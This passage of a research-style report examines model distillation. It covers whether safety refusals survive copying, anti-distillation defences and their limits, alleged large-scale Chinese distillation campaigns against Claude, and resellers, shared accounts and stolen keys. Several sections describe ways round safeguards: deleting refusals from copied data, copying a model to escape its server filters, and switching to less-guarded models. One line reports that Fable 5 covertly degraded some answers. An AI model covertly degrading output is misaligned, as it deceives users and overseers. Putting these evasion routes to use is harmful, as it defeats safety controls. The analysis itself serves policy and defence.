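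Narrow professional skills transfer well too. *PassNet* (2026) tested models on writing compiler passes, which are programs that rearrange a neural network's calculations so that they run faster. It also trained an open-weight Qwen model on 3,899 of the better attempts recorded from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Qwen model's score rose from 0.139 to 0.371, closing about 86% of the gap with frontier models, which scored 0.410.

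Distilled models improve faster at some abilities than at others. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) fitted curves that predict how well these models perform. Using a separate curve for each ability, instead of one for all of them, cut the error on unseen results from 0.542 to 0.275. A developer that measures how easily its model's mathematical ability can be copied therefore can't assume the same about its hacking ability.

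### What the teacher cannot supply

None of these students became a general substitute for its teacher. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that copied text mainly gives a model a start, and that the big gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In that stage, the student has to learn from its own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. Reinforcement learning also requires good practice problems, reliable checking and a lot of engineering.

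*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) supports this. It describes R1-Zero, a version that learned to reason from reinforcement learning alone, without examples of reasoning to copy. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, almost level with the finished R1. R1-Zero was far larger than the students in the comparisons above, which may be why reinforcement learning alone worked so well for it.

Lambert agrees that distillation matters less now, and thinks it helps most when developers are training a model in a new field and need a first set of good examples. Researchers building open training sets have found that a stronger teacher often doesn't produce a better student, and that a smaller model sometimes works best. Lambert builds open models and Beren works at Zyphra, which trains on other models' outputs, so both have reasons to understate the harm. Companies that sell API access have an incentive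 to exaggerate it.

Epoch AI similarly argues in *keeping up with the gpts* that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a developer catch up. But a model trained on another's outputs sometimes overtakes it. Interconnects says Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus inside the company.

The results on copying narrow skills are more worrying for containment, because someone who wants to break into computers needs only one of Claude's skills, while a competing company needs most of them. A few thousand good examples may be enough to teach most of that skill to a capable open-weight model.

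### Do the safeguards come along?

The refusals that a hosted model learned in training are the only safeguards that can appear in its answers. The models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT conversations learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did, and they produced less toxic text when trained on more of those conversations. But someone copying a model can delete the refusals from the training data.

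A student can also lose refusals it had before. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained students that were already safe on a teacher's answers to harmless tasks. The students became more useful but also complied with harmful requests more often. Training on a well-behaved teacher's responses to dangerous requests does not reliably prevent this. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tried it, and the students became less safe.

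Some other kinds of good behaviour get worse, while others improve. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared a distilled reasoning model with an ordinary instruction-trained one. The distilled model gave toxic answers slightly more often (20.3% against 17.7% on harmless prompts) and stereotyped ones about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%), but it leaked private information less often (5% against 22% in one test).

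A student model trained on a teacher model's answers can pick up bad habits that are not visible in the text. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) deliberately weakened teachers' refusals, then trained students on those teachers' answers to harmless questions. The students took on up to 32% of the weakening in one model family and up to 61% in another. Teacher and student always came from the same family, and earlier work suggests that the effect may fail between unrelated models. Abilities can transfer in a similar way, so even if a provider blocks answers about a dangerous subject, the remaining harmless answers may still teach a student something relevant to it.

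Copying a model from its answers does not copy the filters on its server. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of questions on its own and to 8.5% with the company's risk-control system. When the testers added jailbreaks, the figures were 85.9% and 4.3%. The owner of a student model could build a similar system, but someone who copied a model to escape its safeguards would have no reason to.

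### Hiding the working

A provider can hide the reasoning traces that make its model easier to copy. OpenAI and Anthropic give customers summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text. This makes copying less efficient, but Allouah and colleagues found that student models still learned a fair amount from summaries. It also means honest users can no longer check the reasoning or see where it went wrong.

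*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) measured how defensive changes to a model's output, such as hiding its working, affect both the teacher model and the student model that learns from it. The teacher was the open-weight Qwen3-14B, standing in for a hosted model, and the student was a smaller Qwen model trained on 10,000 of its answers. The table gives the strongest version of each defence. All figures are percentages of test problems solved.

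| What the provider does | Student's maths | Student's code | Maths score of the answers users receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Paraphrases answers as freely as possible | 69.4 | 90.2 | about 72 |
| Replaces 30% of answers with wrong ones | 66.6 | 93.9 | about 60 |
| Cuts answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | about 68 |
| Returns only the final answer | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

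Most of these defences hurt customers more than people trying to copy the model. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning of an answer, which is what the student model learns from, and it damaged some of the code that customers received. Removing the step-by-step working was the only defence that greatly reduced what the student learned, and it did so only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that the student could still learn coding because a program already contains its own reasoning.

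The 12.6% is hard to explain because the defence removes the working after the teacher has finished, which should leave a correct final answer correct. If the removal damaged the answers, the student trained on damaged data, and 31.4% overstates the effect of hiding the working. The experiment also used two models from one family and an already capable student.

### Altering the answers

A subtler approach is to change the teacher's choice of words so that people can still use the answer but a student learns less from it. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this using a small stand-in for the copier's model. At each step, it favours tokens that it estimates would make the stand-in worse if used to train it.

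Allouah and colleagues devised a cheaper method. It blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a weaker model, which plays down whatever only the teacher would write:

released ∝ teacher^(1−γ) × weaker model^γ

γ sets the strength. If the weaker model in the three-token example has the student's probabilities and γ is 0.5, the teacher's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.605, 0.250 and 0.145.

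Without a defence, the teacher model solved 87% of school arithmetic problems, and a student model trained on its answers solved about 57%. Savani's method and the blend each lowered the teacher's score to about 82%. An ordinary student scored 34% against Savani's method and 39% against the blend. A student that gave more weight to the most useful answers and less to garbled ones scored 52% and 49%, which removed most of the protection. The remaining 5 to 7 points were about equal to the accuracy that honest users lost. Generating answers also took the provider 2.9 times as long with Savani's method and 1.6 times as long with the blend.

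Another method rewrites the reasoning after the teacher has produced it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) report in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* that this harms even students that start out capable. In their arithmetic test, the student's accuracy fell from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's rose slightly. Allouah and colleagues examined the team's published rewritten traces and found that the median length had dropped from 240 words to 2. With so little reasoning left, users lose about as much as they would if it were hidden.

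Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, avoid most of the drawbacks of altering answers by changing their style only when a request looks malicious. They report that models trained on the altered answers are consistently weaker, while the answers remain mostly correct and arrive with very little delay. The scheme relies on the provider to distinguish copiers from other customers, and Jiang notes that a copier's request can look exactly like anyone else's.

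The defence also relies on secrecy. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) argues that a good defence should be hard to detect, because a copier who notices it can adapt, and should work without knowledge of the copier's model. But a customer whom the provider wrongly suspects of copying would not notice it either. Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when Fable 5 covertly degraded some answers about AI development.

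### Marking the answers

A watermark makes copying easier to prove and barely affects an answer's usefulness. In a common design, a secret rule divides the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. In 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, about 500 would come from the favoured half, give or take 16. Text with 600 almost certainly came from the watermarked model. A student model trained on a lot of watermarked text may pick up a weaker form of the same preference.

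The mark doesn't stop anyone from training a student on the model's answers. To find it, the provider needs text from the suspected student, which is easy to get if the student is on sale and nearly impossible if its owner uses it in private. Even a clear result comes after the student has been trained, and while it might support a lawsuit against a company, it would do little against a criminal.

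### How to tell whether a defence works

Researchers mostly tested these defences against a copier who asks each question once and trains on the answers. Libon and colleagues argue that a claim of success means little unless it specifies a more realistic opponent. They propose stating how many requests the copier can make, how many different prompts they have, and what the API allows, such as returning probabilities or letting users write the beginning of an answer.

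The measured effect of a defense can depend on what the opponent is assumed to do. Libon and colleagues tested Savani's method and found that it cut a student model's accuracy by about 40% under one set of assumptions but by only a few percent under another. The stronger opponents only had to clean up the data, make more requests or use an ordinary feature of some APIs.

Libon and colleagues base the number of requests a copier should be allowed in a test on how many an honest user would need, so a defence that makes more answers wrong has to be tested against more requests. If a defence lowers the chance of a correct answer to 80%, and every new attempt has the same chance, a user will need 1.25 requests on average to get a correct answer. A test with 10,000 prompts should therefore allow the copier at least 12,500 requests.

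Allouah and colleagues would also measure the cost of generating answers and the quality of the reasoning shown to users. Measuring reasoning quality would have exposed the two-word traces. They consider their figures a minimum for how much leaks, because their copier only reweighted answers it already had and sent no follow-up questions.

These standards would matter to a regulator who accepted such a defence as evidence that a hosted model is contained. Libon and colleagues warn that a defence tested against a weak opponent can be worse than none, because people stop looking for something better. In practice, the number of requests a copier can make depends heavily on the provider's prices, rate limits and account checks, and a copier who can use many accounts can make more.

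## How much copying through APIs has taken place?

Anthropic has attributed more than 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to Chinese companies that it accuses of copying them. An exchange is one request and its answer. OpenAI and the US government have made similar accusations but given fewer figures. Nearly all the evidence on volume comes from private company records, and none of it measures how much the Chinese models improved.

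### Anthropic's first count

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges. It tried to copy Claude's skill at agentic coding, in which a model uses other software to work through a long programming task. Moonshot AI, with over 3.4 million, also tried to copy Claude's skills in data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

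DeepSeek's share was just over 150,000, or about 1%. DeepSeek showed Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them, which produced worked solutions to train on. It also had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, and asked for harmless substitutes for questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use these substitutes to train its own models to avoid censored subjects.

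A single request of this kind looks innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The prompt became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times to extract the same narrow skill.

To work out who was behind the accounts, Anthropic compared internet addresses, payment methods and other details attached to the requests. These details led Anthropic to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In MiniMax's case, the timing also matched the company's published product plans. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

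This is strong circumstantial evidence if Anthropic described it accurately. But Anthropic published totals and descriptions without the underlying logs. It also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the same post to argue for limits on chip exports to China. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three companies had responded publicly when the article appeared.

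### Much larger counts

In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of conducting a further 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger figures than either earlier disclosure.

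| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June); over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | None | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
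| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

Alibaba's two periods overlap, so adding both would count some exchanges twice. The total without the June figure is about 206 million. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the online companion to an October 2026 report from an American policy group, gives only 44.8 million because it uses the February and June disclosures. SCSP describes the numbers as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

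Many of the exchanges did not directly produce training text. Zhipu used most of its requests over one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training software. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as their own models' work, and saved at least some of them for training. One company sent over 12,000 requests to test ways of extracting Claude's reasoning, and most of them failed.

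The counts also miss some copying. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought saved conversations with Claude from data vendors, so its training material came from other people's requests. Cloud companies such as Amazon also sell access to Claude, and Amazon promises customers that it won't share their requests with the model's developer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that this can hide copying from the developer, which is best placed to recognise it.

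At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged roughly 850 requests a day, or fewer than one a minute, so a rate limit high enough for ordinary programmers would not have stopped the campaign.

Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's ability to find and exploit security flaws, but gave up on that model because Anthropic's safeguards weakened the results. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Even if a developer protects its best model well, a copier may therefore still obtain similar skills from a less protected one.

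### The American government's advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

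The agencies say that Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen models at software engineering and customer service, that StepFun copied several Claude and GPT-5 models for its Step 4, and that Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that Z.AI used those tokens, along with output from Claude Opus 4.8, to develop step-by-step reasoning.

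The advisory covers four American developers, so it goes beyond what Anthropic could have seen on its own servers. But it is not fully independent, because it repeats Anthropic's earlier public report that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and it cites other industry disclosures.

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. They infer this from the campaigns' size and sophistication. But a company can put a lot of effort into collecting something useful without depending on it. To support the claim, the agencies would need evidence of what these companies could have built without distillation, and they offer none.

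The agencies also say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying. SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that the government directed it.

They advise American developers to take three measures. The first is to look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately uses everything its subscription allows. The second is to alter the answers given to suspected copiers without telling them, for instance by making the reasoning shallower or changing the style. The third is to share information with other developers, cloud companies and services that route requests to many models. SecureWorld points out that the advisory does not specify who would organise the sharing or how the law would protect the participants.

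The second measure may achieve less than the agencies hope, because copiers can clean their data or send more requests. These tactics largely defeated one such defence in tests by Libon and colleagues.

### The dates do not fit

According to the advisory, DeepSeek copied twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. Some of those models did not yet exist when DeepSeek released V3 and R1. The table shows which of the twelve were available by the time of each DeepSeek release.

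| DeepSeek release | Date | Listed models it could have learned from |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | The same two |
| Updated V3 | 24 March 2025 | Also Claude 3.7, out for a month |
| Updated R1 | 28 May 2025 | Also the Gemini 2.5 previews; Claude Sonnet 4 had been out for six days |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Also Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4; GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had been out for about two weeks |
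| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Also Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names OpenAI did not use. The agencies may have meant GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which came out in April 2025.

The later versions of V3 explain part of the mismatch. If "V3" includes V3.2, DeepSeek could have used every model on the list. But it could not have done so by mid-2025, because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The agencies either gave the wrong period or combined several campaigns into one.

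Versions released after January 2025 cannot explain the original R1, whose strong reasoning surprised the AI industry that month. The two listed models that were certainly available, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, could have supplied ordinary questions and answers, but they did not work through problems at length as R1 did. OpenAI's o1 did, and it was on sale by then, but it is not on the agencies' list for DeepSeek. DeepSeek says that it trained R1-Zero without any reasoning to copy, and that the model almost matched R1 on a mathematics competition. DeepSeek could still have copied models that the agencies left out.

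The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. It lists Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. Only later models in the M2 series could have been trained on Gemini 3 Pro's outputs. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These errors are a reason not to rely on the advisory to identify which copied model improved which Chinese one, though they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

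### Did Kimi K3 learn from Fable 5?

In July 2026, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5 on a large scale for its new model Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The September advisory also accused Moonshot of extracting "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Other AI specialists objected that the officials had given no evidence and that copyright does not protect a model's output.

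Xian's count leaves out the roughly three days in June when Fable 5 was on sale before the American government's order. With those days included, Moonshot had about 17 days of possible access, spread over five weeks.

Seventeen days is too little time to build a frontier model from Fable's answers, but enough to add some of them near the end of training. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 requests that Moonshot passed to Claude in one ten-day period. At that rate, Moonshot could have collected about 500,000 answers in that time, and fine-tuning on them need not take long. However, Lambert thinks that, given the timing, Fable probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*).

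Anthropic's September disclosure gives the accusation little support. It says that the vast majority of those 300,000 requests went to Opus models, and that the campaigns Anthropic had attributed since February targeted Opus-class models. The only attempt to copy Fable that it describes was by Zhipu. The evidence that Moonshot copied Anthropic's models is therefore much stronger than the evidence that K3's capabilities came from Fable 5.

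### China's reply

China's Commerce Ministry called the American accusations groundless on 9 September, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said that distillation is a normal technique that companies everywhere use, that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States punished its companies. The Foreign Ministry dismissed the US advisory on distillation as "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

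The Commerce Ministry's defence is more convincing for distillation in general than for these campaigns. Many Chinese developers publish their weights and let others build on them, but the American companies object to false identities and broken terms of service. In the statement as Xinhua reported it, the ministry did not address the fake accounts.

Some American companies also worried that the accusations might lead to broad restrictions. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) describes a letter of 24 July in which Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face asked policymakers to distinguish distillation from unauthorised access to data. They preferred narrow legal and commercial remedies.

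### What the answers would cost

Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure produced 2,000 tokens of output, and the price was $15 per million tokens:

16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

32,000 million tokens × $15 per million = $480,000

Both the length and the price are assumptions. The bill would be $1.28 million at the $40 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2's output. The answers may also have been much longer, since programming tasks and reasoning traces are long. Lambert put the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. That would cost $2.25 million to $6 million at $15 per million, or less if some of those tokens were in the requests, which are cheaper than answers.

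CNAS puts the cost of a frontier training run at hundreds of millions of dollars. If a run costs $200 million, $480,000 is about 0.24% of the cost and $6 million is 3%. The 190 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in September would have cost $5.7 million at 2,000 tokens each, or about $27 million to $71 million at the lengths that Lambert's estimate implies. Companies that used stolen keys or discounted access would have paid less.

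A copier needs more than $480,000 to get a frontier model, because it still has to train a capable model of its own before the answers are of much use. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times the 32 billion in this example. The copier saves part of the cost of writing good examples, grading answers and finding out which training methods work.

The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the copied data. But at $15 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have had to buy about 67 billion tokens to add even $1 million to that figure. The objection makes more sense if the agencies mean what American companies spent to develop the models that DeepSeek copied. DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

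### Volume and ability

CNAS argues that the amount of copied text must matter because it far exceeds what developers normally use for fine-tuning. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1, and CNAS says an equal third of Lambert's total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". That third is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or only about 8 to 21 times as much. DeepSeek's actual share was also far smaller than a third. Its 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set. The argument is stronger for MiniMax, which sent most of the requests.

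Training on more copied text does not reliably make a model more capable. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training a student model on 1,000 well-chosen examples worked about as well as training it on 59,000. A company could therefore copy a valuable skill through a campaign too small to notice, or gain little from millions of repetitive answers.

The best argument that copying works is that competent companies keep paying for it. CNAS says the campaigns would be a remarkable mistake if they brought no benefit. It also says that China has few companies selling expert-written training data, which suggests that Chinese developers get such data from American models. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also says that copying general reasoning can improve a student model's abilities in biology or hacking even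 when the copied text contains little about either. Anthropic gives no figures for these experiments.

Finished models also show signs of copying. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* cites a study that ranked models by how likely they were to have been distilled, with DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max at or near the top. It also cites a statement by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the government had found American watermarks in many Chinese models. Such signs can support a claim that one model learned from another's text, but they can't show how much the model improved as a result.

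Beren does not think copying is the main reason for Chinese progress and expects that ending it would not greatly slow Chinese companies. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from the newsletter Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects), predicts a temporary setback that would hurt small independent developers most, because large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of data from their own products. It also predicts that if Chinese developers needed to buy more data, other companies would start selling it. Even Kratsios said in an April memorandum that copying did not reproduce the American models' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

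The timing of Chinese progress does not show how much copying took place either. SCSP uses an index from Epoch AI that combines more than 50 tests. On that index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. As far as the agencies know, the campaigns that the advisory describes began in late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before them. Chinese developers may have copied earlier without anyone noticing, but they were also improving their own methods.

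To measure the effect directly, someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied text. CNAS explains that outsiders lack the starting model and the company's other training data, and that each American provider has only some of the copied text. Comparing finished models wouldn't isolate the effect either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, but that may be because those skills are easy to copy or because Chinese companies worked hardest on skills that customers pay for.

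## Who gets in through resellers, shared accounts and stolen keys?

Between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found had broken its rules. In *Claude封号简史*, 袁 (2026) cites this figure from Anthropic's share prospectus and puts the amount at $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. Anthropic also banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year. 袁 infers that much of this revenue came from Chinese users, because many people in mainland China use Claude even though Anthropic doesn't sell it there. That is plausible, but the figure covers every kind of violation. A non-release mandate alone would not keep any of these customers out.

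### The chain from developer to user

Many users reach a model through another company. Cloud companies such as Microsoft sell access on their own platforms. Aggregators such as OpenRouter offer models from many developers through one account. The maker of an application, such as a customer-service chatbot, sends its users' requests to a model using its own key. Grey-market services called transfer stations resell access to people the developer would refuse.

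| Route | Who knows the user | Who can see the prompts | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct account | The developer, if the sign-up details are true | The developer | The developer |
| Cloud platform | The cloud company | The cloud company; the developer only under some contracts | The cloud company |
| Aggregator | The aggregator | The aggregator and whoever runs the model | The aggregator |
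| Application | The application's maker | The maker and whoever runs the model | The maker; the developer can cut off the whole application |
| Transfer station | The operator, perhaps only through a payment account | The operator and whoever runs the model | The operator; the developer can ban the operator's accounts |
| Stolen key | Often nobody | Whoever runs the model | The key's owner or the company that issued it, by cancelling the key |

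Some intermediaries make users harder to trace without meaning to help anyone hide. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies have used aggregators that automatically obscure details about their users.

### Transfer stations

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes how a transfer station works. A server outside China receives a customer's request, forwards it under one of the operator's accounts and returns the answer. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and needs no foreign credit card. The usual price is 1 yuan, about 14 cents, for tokens that Anthropic sells for $1.

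Operators keep prices low partly by collecting the free credit that comes with new accounts, misusing student and company discounts, and reselling other customers' unused quota. They also split subscriptions among several people, because a $200 flat-rate plan allows far more use than $200 would buy at API prices. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, adds that some resellers send requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots or pay with stolen credit cards.

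Sellers operate fairly openly. They offer accounts on the shopping site Taobao and on Telegram, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building who said that six of its about 30 tenants resell access to Claude and other models.

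The customers Qian describes include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, and most are not trying to build a rival model. SCSP also cautions that using a transfer station doesn't make someone a copier. But copiers can hide among them. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed copying with requests from unrelated customers. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told Congress in February 2026 that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to conceal where their requests came from.

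Large companies may have other ways to get access. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports allegations that Ant Financial and ByteDance accessed Claude through overseas subsidiaries and Microsoft's Azure cloud.

If Claude really answers a request sent through a transfer station, the request still passes through the safeguards on the server, and a classifier can still block it. But Anthropic can no longer connect the request to a person, or to that person's requests through other accounts. Qian overstates the problem in arguing that the operator of the transfer station, rather than the American developer, controls the running of the model.

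### Why bans do so little

Different people in this trade supply the accounts, run the servers and find the customers. When a developer bans an account, the operator replaces it with another from the pool. If the developer shuts down a whole station, the same suppliers can equip a new one within hours, according to Qian.

Even an identity check that people can cheat makes bans more effective, because it raises the cost of each account. An operator loses money on a banned account only if the ban comes before the account has earned back its cost. Suppose a new account costs $5 and earns $2 a day. It breaks even in two and a half days, so banning it after a week makes little difference. Suppose the developer also requires a passport and a live selfie, and the operator pays a stand-in $30 to provide them. Dealers in an earlier black market that Qian mentions sold people's iris scans for slightly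 less than $30. The account now costs $35 and takes 17.5 days to break even, so the operator loses $21 if it is banned after a week.

Shared subscriptions are harder to recognise because several people can look like one busy customer. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese AI companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

Someone with a stolen key uses the account of a real customer, who may have passed every check. The thief has the same access as the customer until someone notices the theft. The provider then has to cancel the key and issue a new one, because banning the customer would punish the victim.

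### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, that resold stolen access to AI services. Its members collected login credentials that customers had left exposed online and used them to enter services including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They altered what the services could do, then sold access to others with instructions for producing forbidden content. Buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

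Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The court let it seize a website that the group depended on. Some members then blamed one another, and several suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. One tip described a proxy with more than 3,500 users. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Its amended complaint alleges that the Iranian defendant controlled stolen Azure keys, a website and the source code of a tool.

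Because Microsoft hosted the service, it could cancel the keys as well as go after the resellers' infrastructure. But it acted after users had made the images, and a lawsuit is a slow remedy against people in several countries.

### Which model does the buyer get?

A reseller can pass off a cheap model as an expensive one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers used in 187 research papers. The researchers bought access to eight models from each of three popular resellers, sent each model a set of questions and compared the style of the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the model advertised. Two resellers sold a "GPT-5" that answered most like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model. The method was right 96% of the time when tested on models whose identity the researchers knew.

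Four of the 11 cases don't look like fraud, because the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same company, which a dishonest reseller would have little reason to supply.

Zhang and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through the resellers. Qian cites this gap as evidence that resellers swapped in other models. However, the matching test identified all three resellers' versions as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the lower accuracy may have another cause.

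BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) reports far fewer substitutions. Over two weeks in April, its tests found signs of substitution at 10 of 171 resale addresses, and repeated signs at only 2 of 149. The two studies used different tests on different resellers, so neither gives a rate for the whole market. Both may also have missed some substitutions, since *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that tests of a model's text output fail when the substitute is very similar to the original.

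Someone who pays a reseller for GPT-5 and gets a weaker open model hasn't got past OpenAI's access rules. This probably happens more to individuals than to companies that copy models. The NSA, CISA and FBI say these companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of the answers they collect.

### Buying other people's conversations

A transfer station's operator can save every request and answer. Records of programming work are especially useful for training, because they often show which solutions worked. Several Chinese developers told Qian that resellers earn their real profit from these records, but Qian could not verify that operators sell them systematically. Anthropic reported that SenseTime bought conversations, which shows some demand, but not that the conversations came from transfer stations.

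Browser extensions can collect the same material. The security company Koi found eight, with more than 8 million users in total, that copied people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. The most popular, Urban VPN Proxy, began copying them after an automatic update in July 2025. Its publisher passed the conversations to an affiliated data broker and disclosed them for marketing analysis. Koi did not report any sales to AI developers, but the records contained the complete prompts and answers that someone would need to copy a model.

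Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls buying users' conversations with a model "an elusive vector". The buyer never contacts the developer and has no account to ban. The original requests came from ordinary users, so their patterns look normal. Hiding a model's reasoning still limits what the buyer can learn, and a watermark may help prove the copying later.

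### A leak from a vetted programme

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to about 40 companies and other selected partners through Project Glasswing. A handful of people in a private Discord chat also got in that day.

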